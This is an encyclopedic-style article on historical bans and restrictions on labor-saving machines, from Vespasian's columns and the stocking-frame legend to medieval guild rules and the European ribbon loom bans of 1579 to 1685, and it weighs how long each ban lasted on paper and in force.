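# Historical legal bans on labor-saving machines and how long they lasted

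## What counts as a ban, and how to measure its life

A labor-saving machine lets fewer or less skilled workers produce the same output. For more than five centuries, guilds, town councils, monarchs, parliaments and trade unions have tried to stop such machines or slow their spread, usually to protect the people whose work the machines took over. European authorities repeatedly banned the ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once, between 1579 and 1765, and a Tudor statute outlawed the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth. More recently, unions have used contracts to try to limit the use of shipping containers, computers and artificial intelligence. How long these restrictions lasted depends largely on what counts as a restriction and which date marks its end.

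### Bans, negotiated restrictions and staffing rules

A ban is a legally binding rule that forbids people to make, own or use a machine. It may be a statute, a royal edict, a town ordinance or a guild rule. A guild was the association of masters that controlled a craft in its town, and it could fine a member or shut him out of the trade. Councils and princes could also seize and destroy the machine.

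A negotiated restriction is a limit on a machine that a union and employers write into an agreement. It binds only the parties who signed, and a union that catches an employer breaking it goes to arbitration, sues or strikes. Unions have often given up such limits in buyouts, in which workers accept the machine in return for payments or job guarantees.

A staffing rule allows the machine but requires a set number of workers to run or accompany it. Legislatures and regulators set some of these rules and enforce them with fines, and unions obtain others by contract. An owner who must keep paying the old crew saves little by buying the machine, so a strict staffing rule can discourage its use almost as much as a ban.

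Workers feared these machines because they lost wages to them, and rulers feared the unrest that could follow. London silk weavers broke machines in 1675, and other attacks followed in the early eighteenth century, according to the Regional Furniture Society (2022). English parishes also had to support their own poor, so an employer's savings on labor could become a cost to the neighbors. Many people believed that a trade had only so much work to share, so a machine that did the work of ten men would leave nine without any. Economists now call this the lump of labor fallacy, since cheaper goods can raise demand and create jobs elsewhere, though the new jobs often go to other people in other places.

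### Life on paper and life in force

A ban has two durations. Its life on paper is the number of years from its adoption to its formal repeal or expiry. Its life in force is the number of years it kept most users from adopting the machine.

Suppose a town council bans a button-making press in 1600. Inspectors fine the first few offenders, and the workshops obey. In 1630 the council runs short of money and dismisses the inspectors, and by 1635 most workshops own a press. The council doesn't repeal the ordinance until the town rewrites its laws in 1735. The ban was law for 135 years but effective for about 35.

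An unenforced ban can still matter. *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills* (E. W. Cooney, 1991) describes clothworkers in Wiltshire and Somerset who rioted against gig mills in 1802, angrier because they had discovered that the old law against the machine had not been repealed.

Measuring how long a ban was law requires only the dates it began and ended. Measuring how long it was effective is harder, because the historian has to show that the ban kept the machine out and that high costs or weak demand would not have done so anyway. Several of the best-known stories about banned machines fail one of these tests.

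### Vespasian's columns

The Roman emperor Vespasian, who ruled from 69 to 79, has a reputation as an early opponent of machinery, based on one sentence in Suetonius's *The Life of Vespasian*, written around 120. An engineer promised to move heavy columns to the Capitol cheaply. Vespasian rewarded him well for the invention but declined to use it, saying "You must let me feed my poor commons."

Suetonius placed the anecdote in a chapter on the emperor's generosity, next to salaries for teachers of rhetoric and gifts to poets. He mentions no edict or penalty, and he describes nothing that would have stopped another builder from hiring the same engineer. Vespasian was a customer who chose the more expensive method because he wanted to pay the wages. Later readers added the general principle, as in an older English translation, *Divus Vespasianus*, where an editor's note calls the remark "the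 usual argument in all times against the introduction of machinery."

### William Lee's stocking frame

In the popular version of the story, Elizabeth I inspected William Lee's stocking frame, a knitting machine, in 1589 and refused him a patent because it would ruin the hand knitters. The World Bank's *World Development Report* for 2019 attributed a quotation to her, and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson opened a chapter of *Why Nations Fail* with the episode. *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, traces the footnotes in both. The World Bank's leads to a county history in which the blogger could not find the quotation, and the book's leads to a village website where Lee speaks in the first person.

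The speech seems to go back to Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader who published a history of the framework knitters in 1831. Henson got it from old stocking makers. Negley Harte points out in *William Lee's Knitting Invention* that one of them died in 1790, when Henson was five.

Harte found very little evidence from Lee's own lifetime. Lee signed a partnership agreement in 1600 and petitioned the City of London in 1605. The London Weavers' Company admitted him in 1609, and by 1612 he was setting up a workshop in Rouen. None of these documents mentions the queen. The chronicler Edmund Howes wrote in 1618 only that Lee left for France "because he was not regarded in England." Elizabeth first appears in *Calverton, and Salterford*, part of Robert Thoroton's 1677 county history, which says that Lee or his brother James worked the loom in front of her but does not mention a refusal. *William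 Lee (1563-1614)*, a page by Christ's College, Cambridge, which claims him as a former student, nonetheless states the refusal as fact.

Even if Henson's account is accurate, Elizabeth did not ban the frame. He says she had "too much love to my poor people" to fund the invention or grant a monopoly on it, but would have looked more kindly on a patent for silk stockings, which few of her subjects made. A patent was then an exclusive right from the crown, so without one, Lee and everybody else remained free to build frames. The Weavers' Company also treated the machine as lawful, taking £2 from Lee on admission and expecting £1 more for each loom he set up.

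The state soon supported the machine's use. Framework knitters petitioned Oliver Cromwell in 1657 and dated their company from that year, and Charles II extended its charter to all England and Wales in 1663, according to Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024). The number of frames grew from 700 in 1669 to 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714, according to the same account. The antiquary John Aubrey heard that Cromwell had made it a felony to take a frame out of the country.

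### The sawmills that Parliament never outlawed

The English sawmill story is odder because people at the time believed there was a ban. Dutch millers had sawn timber by wind power since the 1590s, and a mill cut as much in four or five days as hand sawyers did in sixty. England had almost no sawmills before the late eighteenth century. According to English dictionaries, Parliament had prohibited them "because they would spoil the Sawyers Trade and ruin a great many Families."

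Historians disagree about where that sentence first appeared. Bowett (2008), in *London's First Commercial Sawmill*, quotes it from Richard Neve's builder's dictionary of 1726. Cooney found nothing on the subject in Neve and thought the first source was probably the *Builder's Dictionary* of 1734. Later compilers copied the claim with little change, and it was still in print in 1819–20.

In 1768 Robert Dossie, writing for the Society of Arts, a London body that gave prizes for useful inventions, denied that any such act had ever existed. Cooney later searched the journals of both Houses of Parliament and an index of statutes, and found neither a prohibition nor a repeal. He remained slightly uncertain because a fire at Westminster in 1834 had destroyed some parliamentary records. The only actual prohibition he could name was a 1635 order in which Charles I forbade the use of a single wind-powered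 mill, perhaps as much to protect the quality of the boards as to protect the sawyers.

Parliament did protect a mill. The timber merchant Charles Dingley built it at Limehouse, on the Thames, in 1767, with the Society's encouragement. Sawyers attacked it the following May. Parliament gave Dingley £2,000 and in 1769 made it a felony to damage sawmills and similar engines.

So the ban was never law, but Dossie thought the false belief that it was law was perhaps the main reason so few people had tried to build mills. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, makes a similar argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which uses the sawmills as an example of a technology that legal uncertainty delayed for centuries.

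The evidence after 1768 counts against this. By then Dossie had published his denial and Parliament had publicly sided with the mills, but they still did not spread. Lysons, a topographer, reported in 1795 that the Limehouse mill had stood unused for many years. Sawmilling expanded rapidly only in the 1820s, with steam power. Bowett shows that earlier in the eighteenth century it had been cheaper to buy boards cut by foreign mills. Holland sent about 278,000 oak boards to England and Wales in 1720. In a second article under the same title, Cooney (1998) added that Dutch mills had cheap water transport and a large shipbuilding industry to supply, whereas English hand sawyers needed hardly any capital and could dig a pit wherever there was work. He still allowed that fear of the sawyers might have deterred an investor who expected only a modest profit.

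If Parliament had passed the act, historians would probably have credited it, mostly wrongly, with keeping sawmills out of England for a century. The ban would not have saved the sawyers' trade either, because Dutch boards would have kept arriving. This is leakage, the flow of machines, banned goods or production between places with a ban and places without one. Dossie recognized this and argued that a prohibition would have helped no particular group of men.

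### Did Ottoman sultans ban printing?

In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s on pain of death, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and it lasted until 1727. That would make it one of the longest machine bans on record. Since a press did the work of many copyists, the ban would belong on any list of bans on labor-saving machines.

Nobody has produced either decree. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story from early modern Europe, through Ottoman writers who adopted it in the nineteenth century, to the historians who established it in the twentieth. Roger Pearse summarizes the article at length, with translated documents, in *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), a blog post that he later updated. André Thevet, a French priest, is the first person known to have published the claim, in 1584, about a century after the supposed event.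 He described a ban on using printed books.

Other evidence casts doubt on an Ottoman ban on printing. In 1588 Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Count Luigi Marsigli, who had lived among the Ottomans and knew their language, denied that any prohibition existed. He said the Turks did not use presses because they wanted to protect the livelihoods of Constantinople's copyists, who by his estimate numbered ninety thousand.

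Pearse disagrees and thinks there was "plainly a ban in practical effect." Some evidence supports him. In a book published in English in 1585, a French traveler reported that Jewish printers in the empire could publish in Hebrew, Greek or Latin but were not permitted to print Turkish or Arabic. Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, asked the sultan for permission to open a press. In 1727 Ahmed III allowed him to print dictionaries, histories and scientific works, but excluded books of religious law, Koranic exegesis, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. That exclusion is the strongest documentary evidence of a restriction, though it applied to subjects rather than to the press itself.

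Still, printing barely grew after it was permitted in 1727, so something other than a decree was holding it back, at least from then on. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the serious beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking lands to the nineteenth century. Pearse also remarks that a sultan's decree lasted only for his reign. If so, even the ban Thevet describes lapsed when Selim died in 1520, after 37 years on paper rather than more than two centuries.

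### What the record leaves out

People kept retelling these four stories because each has a monarch and a doomed invention, while duller rules were more often forgotten. Maas argues that people underestimate how often governments have succeeded in giving up technologies, because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they dropped. The record of machine bans has errors in both directions, because writers have repeated bans that never existed and an unknown number of small-town ordinances have been forgotten.

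The end of a ban is the worst-documented part of its history. A council had to announce a new ban, and its clerk recorded it, but when the council stopped enforcing the ban a generation later, there was often no decision to record. Court records do not settle the matter, because there are no prosecutions either when everybody obeys a ban or when everybody ignores it. Historians then have to rely on indirect signs, such as a count of machines or a petition complaining that nobody takes the rule seriously. For example, Charles I's order of 1635 has a firm start date, but Cooney gives no end date.

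## Guild and town restrictions before 1600

Medieval towns were well placed to keep out machines because they already controlled who could work. Craft guilds spread across Europe from about 1100, and by the thirteenth century practising a trade in most towns required a licence from that trade's guild. According to Sheilagh Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds*, the system lasted another three to six centuries, depending on the country.

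### How a guild could stop a machine

A guild's power began with compulsory membership. In 1231 the margraves of Brandenburg ruled that only members of the craft could cut cloth in the town of Stendal, and that anyone else who did so owed the guild three talents. A weavers' ordinance of 1233 set a fine or a year's exclusion from the craft for breaking the rules. Both texts are in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook, a collection of translated documents. Fines and entrance fees went to the city, so the councillors had a reason to back the guild.

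A master who set up a forbidden machine could lose his living, and an inventor from outside the guild could not legally sell what the machine made. Ogilvie describes how guilds also tried to reach beyond their own members by lobbying rulers against new devices, blocking imports based on new ideas, and boycotting goods and workers from places that used a forbidden technique. A boycott could badly hurt journeymen, trained workers who had not yet become masters, because many guilds required them to spend years travelling from town to town for work.

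The penalties could be heavy when a court supported the guild. Ogilvie's best examples come from after 1600 and concern labor rules, but they show roughly how large the fines could be. In 1669 a German town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter about a year of a maidservant's wages for employing a woman to weave. In 1781 a guild in Normandy fined a journeyman pinmaker five years' wages for leaving his master against its rules, and the town authorities approved.

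Guild restrictions were hard to enforce because inspection was weak. Guild officers called searchers visited workshops, but S. R. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argues that they saw only a small share of them, on dates and routes known in advance. In the seventeenth century, when London had nearly half a million people, its guild of barrel makers inspected at most 30 workplaces every three months. Searchers also had to judge from the finished product whether a master had broken a technical rule, so they could miss a new process that left no mark on the goods. Some masters refused to let them in. London's gold and silver wire-drawers agreed to keep out any officer who was also a competitor, because a member feared for his trade secrets.

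Public officials had more power to destroy machines, and they sometimes used it against craftsmen. Epstein reports that artisans in Languedoc, in southern France, had devised machinery similar to the gig mill, and that state cloth inspectors destroyed it in 1728.

### Spinning wheels, wool cards and fulling mills

The best-documented early restrictions concern the spinning wheel, which probably reached Europe from the Muslim cotton industries in the decades around 1200. Before then, women spun with a drop spindle, a weighted stick that twisted the fibers as it fell. On the great wheel, a belt turned the spindle much faster, so a spinner made roughly 350 meters of yarn an hour instead of 110. *The impact of technological change on medieval fashion* (Wilson, 2022) gives a similar estimate of about a threefold gain.

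Venice restricted the spinning wheel in 1224, Bologna in 1256, Paris in 1268, Speyer in 1280, Abbeville in 1288, Siena in 1292 and Douai in 1305. Towns in the Low Countries followed. Some of these rules banned the wheel altogether, but more banned it only for the warp, the lengthwise threads that take the strain on the loom, and allowed it for the weft, the crosswise threads.

This was formally a ban on a labor-saving machine, but its purpose was to protect the quality of the cloth. A spinner turned the great wheel with one hand and had only the other to control the yarn, which came out weak and uneven. A Bruges handbook of trades, written around 1349, includes the complaint that wheel-spun yarn had "too many knots." Most hand spinners were women, many lived in the countryside, and they had no guild to represent them. A council trying to protect their work would probably not have allowed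 the wheel for weft, which contained more than half the wool in a Flemish broadcloth.

The rules on wool cards have clearer end dates. Cards were pairs of boards set with fine wire hooks, used to untangle wool before it was spun on a wheel. Brussels banned them in 1365, except for its cheaper cloth, and lifted the ban in 1467, after 102 years on paper. In the same reform it repealed its restrictions on wheel-spun warp, and Leuven repealed its own shortly afterward. Leiden banned cards in 1363 and still had the ban when its old cloth industry collapsed in the late sixteenth century, more than two hundred years later. There is no record of a restriction in England, where a statute of 1464 recognized carding as a normal part of the trade.

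Brussels may have repealed its restriction because the spinning wheel had improved. By about 1480 a German artist had drawn a new type, later called the Saxony wheel, which twisted the yarn and wound it up in a single motion. Later versions had a foot treadle, which left both hands free. The connection with the repeal is conjecture, and spinners may instead have learned to make stronger yarn on the old wheel.

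Fulling meant pounding newly woven cloth in water and cleaning agents until the fibers matted together. Two men treading a fine broadcloth in a tub took three to five days, while a water mill with heavy hammers took about twenty hours with one attendant. Makers of high-quality cloth widely refused to use the mills in the late thirteenth century. Historians used to treat this as a standard example of guild obstruction, but Epstein argues that the early mills damaged fine fabric and that opposition disappeared once the mills improved.

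These restrictions probably lasted as long as they did because inspectors could detect violations. Officials examined expensive cloth before they sealed it for export, and poor warp yarn was a visible defect. Several towns that banned cards for their best cloth allowed them for cheaper, unsealed cloth. A ban on a machine whose output looked just like handwork would have been much harder to enforce.

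### Toruń, Cologne and Nuremberg

Histories of technology often cite three more cases, in which the authorities seem to have objected to the machine itself or to novelty in general. The evidence for these cases is weaker.

In 1523 the town of Toruń (Thorn in German) supposedly forbade its craftsmen to devise or use anything new. Many retellings credit the order to King Sigismund I of Poland. Sigismund did reorganize the town's government that year, and his reform, the *Reformatio Sigismundi*, set up a new representative body. This may be how his name became attached to a rule for craftsmen. The town was willing to restrict craftsmen, and the pewterers' statute of the same year barred pewterers from the annual fairs at Danzig, Elbing, Marienburg, Warsaw and Königsberg. But the general order against novelty names no machine, and it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking it. Its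 end date is unknown, and without records of fines there is no way to estimate how long it was enforced.

In the early fifteenth century, Cologne's council reportedly refused to let a man set up a yarn-twisting mill because it would have taken work from people who twisted yarn by hand. If the story is right, it is a much clearer case of protecting jobs than the spinning wheel. Epstein, however, cites Cologne as a place where craftsmen innovated, because in 1397 somebody there introduced a new wheel that combined the twisting and spinning of silk. Both accounts could be true, since a council might accept a device that the silk workers owned and refuse one that belonged to an outsider. Refusing one man's request is narrower than banning a machine, and this refusal too has no known end date.

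Nuremberg's council is said to have suppressed an improved lathe in the sixteenth century. If it did, no guild was directly responsible, because the city did not let its metalworkers form one. Riddick (2026), in *The Branch-Breaker of 1490*, explains that Nuremberg classed its bronze casters and redsmiths as "sworn crafts." They answered to officials from the city's ruling families, who controlled their labor and their copper imports. Nuremberg had allowed a good deal of machinery. Its wire-makers began experimenting with automatic machines in 1390, according to Epstein, and around 1410 they built a water-powered bench for drawing wire. How long any action against the lathe lasted is unknown.

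### Ogilvie and Epstein on guilds and new techniques

Ogilvie thinks guilds held technology back overall, though other historians disagree. In her account, guilds existed to win legal privileges, and their members shared the profits with the rulers who enforced them. Cheaper methods threatened those profits. Many guildsmen also held the lump of labor belief, that there is only a fixed amount of work to go around. She quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who warned that a shoemaker with new tools, making 70 shoes a day where others made 20, would ruin 100 or 200 others. He exaggerated, since by his own figures such a man would replace two or three shoemakers, but his fear was evidently real.

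Her strongest evidence comes from comparing places with and without strong guilds. In the eighteenth century, English inventors and manufacturers introduced the machines of the Industrial Revolution in towns without guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham, and the older guild towns fell behind. In the Bohemian town of Brno, woollen production began to grow rapidly in the 1760s, as soon as the weavers' guilds lost their power over entry to the trade and over technology. Leiden limited or banned textile guilds, and its manufacturers introduced hundreds of new fabrics and many new devices between 1580 and 1797.

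Epstein thinks guilds existed mainly to train people. A master who spent years teaching an apprentice could lose him to a rival as soon as he became useful, so guilds made teaching worthwhile by enforcing apprenticeship contracts. Journeymen and migrating masters then carried techniques between towns, which mattered a great deal when craftsmen learned mostly by watching and doing. Epstein cites an estimate that labor productivity in high-quality woollens rose by about 240 percent under guild control between the late thirteenth century and the seventeenth, which is only about a third of a percent a year.

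He also notes that fewer than 20 percent of English patents between 1660 and 1799 were for labor-saving inventions, while more than 60 percent aimed to save capital or improve quality. He takes this as a sign of what craftsmen wanted from new technology. The figure may understate their interest in saving labor, since patentees had good reason not to advertise that their machines would put people out of work.

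The training argument has been the most vulnerable part of Epstein's case. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, found little evidence that guilds succeeded in enforcing apprenticeship. Ogilvie adds that women and Jews, whom guilds usually refused to train, learned the same skills anyway, and that customers willingly hired them. In *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, she also criticizes defenders of the guilds for relying mainly on laws and literary sources, gathered impressionistically from many countries and periods.

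Ogilvie and Epstein disagree less about bans than about guilds in general. Ogilvie accepts that guild masters invented and adopted some new techniques, and Epstein accepts that guilds opposed others, especially in recessions and in trades with many small producers. They disagree about how much this opposition mattered. Epstein thinks that when one guild refused a technique, another was likely to adopt it, and that a guild could rarely enforce a restriction alone. Guild members were often divided, because a wealthy master might profit from a machine that would ruin a poor one. In sixteenth-century Liège, small drapers opposed improved looms because they feared that larger producers would gain from them. The side that won such a dispute still needed the town council's support, which rulers could withdraw. Between 1548 and 1552 the emperor Charles V abolished the guilds' political privileges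 in 27 German cities.

The early cases favor Epstein on who imposed the bans. The orders in Toruń, Cologne and Nuremberg are all attributed to a king or a council. Leiden's ban on wool cards is especially hard to explain by guilds alone, because by Ogilvie's account the town abolished its craft guilds around the start of the sixteenth century, yet the ban continued for decades afterward. Merchants could be just as hostile to new machines. In seventeenth-century Lyon, which had no silk guild at the time, Italian importers of silk goods pressed their clients to reject a new silk loom.

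Ogilvie's argument that the rules had an effect is the stronger one. She concedes that people broke them constantly, but points out that illegal work carried extra costs and risks. In 1706, unlicensed wigmakers in Paris were bribing guild officials with one to two years of a journeyman's wages. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings every year from 1598 to 1760 on lobbying and disputes with outsiders. People do not usually pay that much to defend or evade rules that have no effect.

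### Guild-free enclaves and permits from neighbouring states

The easiest way to escape a guild was often to move. Many towns had suburbs or enclaves where guild rules did not apply, and the countryside was even harder to police. Ogilvie reports that by 1782, 85 percent of cotton manufacturing in Normandy, one of the most industrial provinces of France, was in small, scattered enclaves without guilds. All of the province's woollen, stocking, metal, paper, glass, chemical and ceramics industries were in such enclaves too.

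She attributes this to guild obstacles to new techniques and practices. That is probably part of the explanation, but manufacturers had other reasons to leave town. Epstein describes a mid-seventeenth-century complaint in which Milan's woollen producers listed the advantages of their rural competitors. The rural producers paid less duty on oil and wool, owed nothing to the merchants' guild, had lower rents, and got the best spinners by dealing with them directly. The only item related to craft guilds was that city manufacturers had to hire expensive Milanese weavers, and in fact they were already hiring cheaper ones in the countryside. The Normandy figure also dates from the eighteenth century and covers whole industries rather than machines, so it cannot show how well a particular medieval ban worked.

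A guild ban could be effective inside a town while manufacturers evaded it by leaving. Fewer would have bothered to leave if the rules had no effect there. But once they had left, their goods competed with those of the masters who stayed and obeyed, and the rules then protected a shrinking share of the trade.

In the Rhineland, which was divided among many small states, entrepreneurs who met guild opposition at home got factory permits from a neighbouring state. Ogilvie names the Rhineland and Saxony, whose rulers had been weakening their guilds since the sixteenth century, as the first regions in German-speaking central Europe to introduce English textile machinery. In Austria, Württemberg, Bavaria and Silesia, by contrast, guilds kept government protection and blocked innovations long into the nineteenth century. To block machine competition from across a border, a guild needed neighbouring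 states to ban the machine too, or its own government to keep out the goods. Ribbon weavers' guilds obtained such measures in much of Europe.

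## The ribbon loom bans, 1579 to 1765

For nearly two centuries, ribbon weavers asked town councils, princes and emperors to keep the ribbon loom out of their trade, and many of those authorities agreed. The English called it the engine loom, the Dutch the *lint-molen*, and the Germans the *Bandmühle*, or ribbon mill. The weavers were defending a growing business. According to Burghartz's *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a chapter in a history of Basel, knee breeches and stockings came into fashion in the seventeenth century and created mass demand for silk garters, braid and trimmings.

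### How one weaver made sixteen ribbons

At an ordinary loom, the weaver presses a pedal to lift half the warp threads, passes a shuttle carrying the weft thread through the gap, and pulls a swinging frame called the batten toward him to press the new thread into place. Then he lifts the other half of the warp and repeats the process. A ribbon takes the same movements as a wider cloth, but each round adds much less fabric.

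The ribbon loom held sixteen or more narrow warps side by side in one frame. Its batten carried a small shuttle for each warp and could slide sideways as well as swing back and forth. One sideways push sent every shuttle through its warp, and one pull pressed all the new threads into place. With about the same movements needed to weave one ribbon, the weaver could make sixteen or more, even in different patterns.

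Some looms had machinery underneath that moved the batten and shuttles. A boy who knew nothing about weaving could drive it, because the mechanism controlled the order and direction of every movement. Somebody still had to watch the threads. A loom shown in Frankfurt in 1665 reportedly wove by itself until a thread broke and someone had to knot it.

Sixteen ribbons was close to the practical limit for most looms because wider machines were awkward to use, but one workshop near Milan had thirty looms that each wove 24. A wooden ribbon loom from 1776 in the Basel Historical Museum is 2 meters high, 2.4 meters wide and 1.4 meters deep, which would have made it hard to hide from an inspector.

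If the weaver kept up his old pace, sixteen ribbons took him as long as one, and the weaving time per ribbon fell by about 94 percent. In practice he probably saved less. Paolo Sarotti, who represented Venice in London, wrote in 1675 that one person could weave more in a day on the new loom than in a week on an ordinary one (*Venice*, 1947, British History Online). With a six-day working week, that means at least six times the output, or at least 83 percent less weaving time per ribbon. If the London looms also made sixteen ribbons at once, they could have matched his account while running at as little as 38 percent of the ordinary pace, which is plausible because one broken thread could stop all sixteen ribbons.

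Weaving was only one stage of making a ribbon. Women sorted and twisted the silk, dyers colored it, and women and children wound it onto small spools. The loom did not shorten any of these tasks, so the total labor in a ribbon fell proportionally less than the weaving time did. Wages in the weaving stage could fall by more, however, if a boy replaced a trained weaver.

### The murdered inventor of Danzig

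The earliest report of a ban is also the least reliable. In a book published in Venice in 1636, the Italian writer Lancellotti repeated a story from Anton Moller of Danzig, now Gdańsk. Moller said that about fifty years earlier he had seen an ingenious machine there that wove four to six pieces at once. According to the story, the city council feared that the machine would reduce many workers to beggary, so it suppressed the machine and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned.

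Lancellotti's passage appeared in print in 1636, and counting back fifty years from then gives 1586. If he wrote it in 1629, the date is 1579. The conventional starting date of 1579 for the ribbon loom bans is therefore an estimate that depends on one man's round number.

The machine is plausible, because four to six pieces is a modest claim and Dutch weavers were using similar looms within a few decades. The murder is much more doubtful. Lancellotti was writing in another country, half a century after the supposed killing, and could not give the inventor's name or say how he died. A secret killing would leave little evidence, so nobody can disprove the story, but it is a poor guide to how councils usually punished inventors.

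### Dutch limits and the looms next door

The next report comes from the scholar Boxhorn, who told his students in Leiden that some people there had invented a loom about twenty years earlier on which one worker easily made more than several others could. Weavers rioted and complained until the magistrates banned it. A student took a copy of the lectures to Germany in 1641, so the ban probably dates from about 1621 or slightly before.

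On August 11, 1623 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, set rules on the ribbon loom for the whole country. Its members complained that the looms had been in use for several years and had ruined many thousands of weavers. The proclamation may have severely restricted the loom without banning it entirely, though later writers often described it as a total ban. The assembly renewed the restrictions in 1639 and 1648. On December 5, 1661 it allowed somewhat wider use and defined more precisely what weavers could do with the loom.

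The renewals could mean that the assembly still took the rule seriously or that weavers were ignoring it. The 1661 change is easier to interpret. After 38 years, the Dutch authorities chose to narrow the rule rather than enforce it more strictly.

The Dutch also strictly prohibited exporting the loom, according to Burghartz, which suggests that they valued the machine even while they restricted it. An export ban could protect Dutch weavers from foreign competitors, but it could also preserve an advantage for the Dutch merchants who were allowed to use the loom.

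On December 24, 1664, the government of the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium, also banned the loom. Officials complained in the proclamation that large quantities of ribbon-mill goods were arriving secretly from Vianen and Culemborg, small lordships beside the Dutch Republic with their own rulers and laws. A merchant could probably escape the Dutch restrictions by moving a few miles, and his customers could then smuggle the ribbons south. The Brussels government could search workshops at home for a loom more than two meters wide, but it had no power over Vianen, and ribbon is light and easy to hide.

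### Hoffmann's smuggled loom in Basel

Emanuel Hoffmann, a young man from Basel who had been staying with relatives in Amsterdam, smuggled a loom out of Haarlem in violation of the Dutch export ban and brought it home early in 1667. He persuaded the city council to allow its use. Other merchants copied him, and by 1670 Basel had 22 of the new looms. The museum gives a different account, in which Hoffmann came from Haarlem and designed the loom himself, and Basel's weavers reconstructed it around 1670.

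Basel's guild ribbon weavers protested in 1670 and asked the council to forbid anyone to bring in the loom, according to Topkaya, Hochreiter and Heiniger in *Produzieren und Finanzieren*, part of a later volume of the city history. They feared competition from merchants with more capital and better machines. They also feared for the reputation of the city's goods, because Germans regarded mill-woven ribbons as shoddy and were threatening to ban them, which could have hurt handweavers too.

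In return, the merchants proposed that the city tax exports of mill-woven ribbons, so that the treasury would profit as their business grew. They also had a new board, the Directorium der Kaufmannschaft, to advise the council on trade. France was making it harder for Basel's merchants to carry Parisian fashion goods to Germany, and ribbons gave them a product of their own to sell there.

Of the two city histories, Burghartz presents the decision as a victory for the merchants, while Topkaya and colleagues call it a compromise, in which the council banned the loom inside the city walls and allowed it in the countryside that Basel ruled. Both descriptions may be accurate. The guild won its ban in the city, but the merchants were happy to weave in the countryside, where they had employed villagers since the early seventeenth century to avoid guild rules and pay lower wages.

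The merchants lent looms and silk to village families. Local joiners and locksmiths built and repaired the looms, and carriers brought dyed yarn from the city. One large firm, Forcart-Weiss, later employed about fifty people in its city building, mostly on preparatory work, while villagers wove most of its ribbons.

The number of looms in Basel's industry rose from 22 in 1670 to 222 in 1690 and 2,206 in 1786. Based on Sarotti's estimate of the productivity gain, the looms of 1786 could do the work of at least 13,000 weavers using ordinary looms. The whole city had about 15,000 inhabitants. Basel became the leading producer of silk ribbons in Europe, and by 1870 it had around 9,000 looms, more than 1,500 of them power-driven.

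Once the city had an advantage, its council tried to keep other places from getting the loom, much as the Dutch had. In 1722 it banned people in the countryside from exporting ribbon looms, though city manufacturers could still send them to their own branches abroad. In 1737 it banned subjects who worked in the factories from taking jobs abroad and threatened to confiscate the property of those who did. Later it offered rewards to informers.

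Workers left anyway. Hans Peter Thommen had run his own ribbon business in the countryside until the council reserved that trade for city merchants. A Prussian official recruited him, and in 1731 he went to Potsdam with a group of weavers, but he had little success there. Other Basel weavers helped run ribbon mills in Marseille and Nîmes from the 1730s.

### London in 1675

English ribbon weavers also asked for a ban but did not get one. Sarotti reported that French weavers brought the engine loom to London and English weavers then adopted it. Few people could afford it at first, but as more could, ribbons became plentiful and prices fell. The poorer weavers, who worked ordinary looms with their wives, repeatedly petitioned the magistrates to prohibit the machine. The magistrates refused because they thought a ban would damage the people's liberty, trade and the public convenience.

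In August 1675 the weavers began breaking into houses and burning the looms in the street. They destroyed at least 85 engine looms belonging to 24 owners over about four days, according to the historian Tim Harris, quoted in Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*. Of the 201 suspects who came to court, 11 were women. By contrast, Harris writes, there is no evidence that women took part in the more political riots of Charles II's reign.

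The court records in British History Online's *Middlesex Sessions Rolls* include the case of Robert Bowes. On August 10, a crowd of two hundred entered his house in Whitechapel and burned ten of his looms, which the court valued at £120. It valued other people's looms at about £6 or £7 each. Sarotti's figure of fifty doubles, which were gold coins, was several times higher, so he may have heard the price of an exceptionally good machine.

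The government worried more about a wider revolt than about the looms. It sent soldiers to patrol with the city militia, but some of the militia seem to have sympathized with the weavers. The authorities prosecuted a sergeant for making too little effort to stop the riot, but the Attorney General halted the case. A jury acquitted an officer tried for releasing a prisoner. According to Sarotti, the sergeant major of the city militia went to prison for following his orders too slowly.

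Eleven rioters stood trial together at the Old Bailey that September. A pamphlet published the same year, *A True Narrative of All the Proceed Against the Weavers*, reports that the judges told them they could have been charged with high treason, but that the king had chosen a lesser charge that did not carry the death penalty. Three confessed and were fined 20 marks. The other eight were fined 500 marks each, about £333, and had to stand in the pillory on three days. At the court's valuations, 500 marks would have bought between 28 and 55 looms.

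While the crowd was outside an owner's house, one defendant got the owner to sign a bond promising to pay £100 if he ever used his engine again, and the rioters left. The judges took the bond as evidence that the defendant was a ringleader.

Sarotti heard that the remaining rioters planned to appeal to Parliament when it met. Other groups were making similar demands. Boatmen wanted the government to suppress hackney coaches, which were taking passengers from the ferries, and hatters wanted to drive out their French competitors.

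### The emperor's ban

German weavers had much more success with the authorities. Nuremberg's council reportedly banned the loom in 1664. In 1666 somebody asked the Frankfurt council and the emperor for permission to set one up but did not get it. Cologne banned the loom in 1676.

By then the ribbon weavers understood that town bans were not enough. They and the councils of Augsburg and Cologne asked Frederick Casimir, the count of Hanau, to seek a ban throughout the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation of several hundred principalities and cities whose emperor depended on local rulers to enforce his decrees. The count took the request to the princes. An imperial declaration of January 8, 1681 called a ban useful and necessary, but the emperor did not issue the decree until January 5, 1685. Frankfurt's council added its own resolution that September. According to an undated story, Hamburg's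 council had a loom burned in public.

The decree covered the ribbons as well as the looms, so it threatened Basel. The emperor had no authority over the workshops there, since Basel belonged to the Swiss Confederation, but he could close the German market to its goods. Even so, Burghartz writes that Basel became the market leader for silk ribbons in the empire during the 1680s, the same decade as the ban. She takes the date from Pfister (2008), in *Craft guilds and technological change*.

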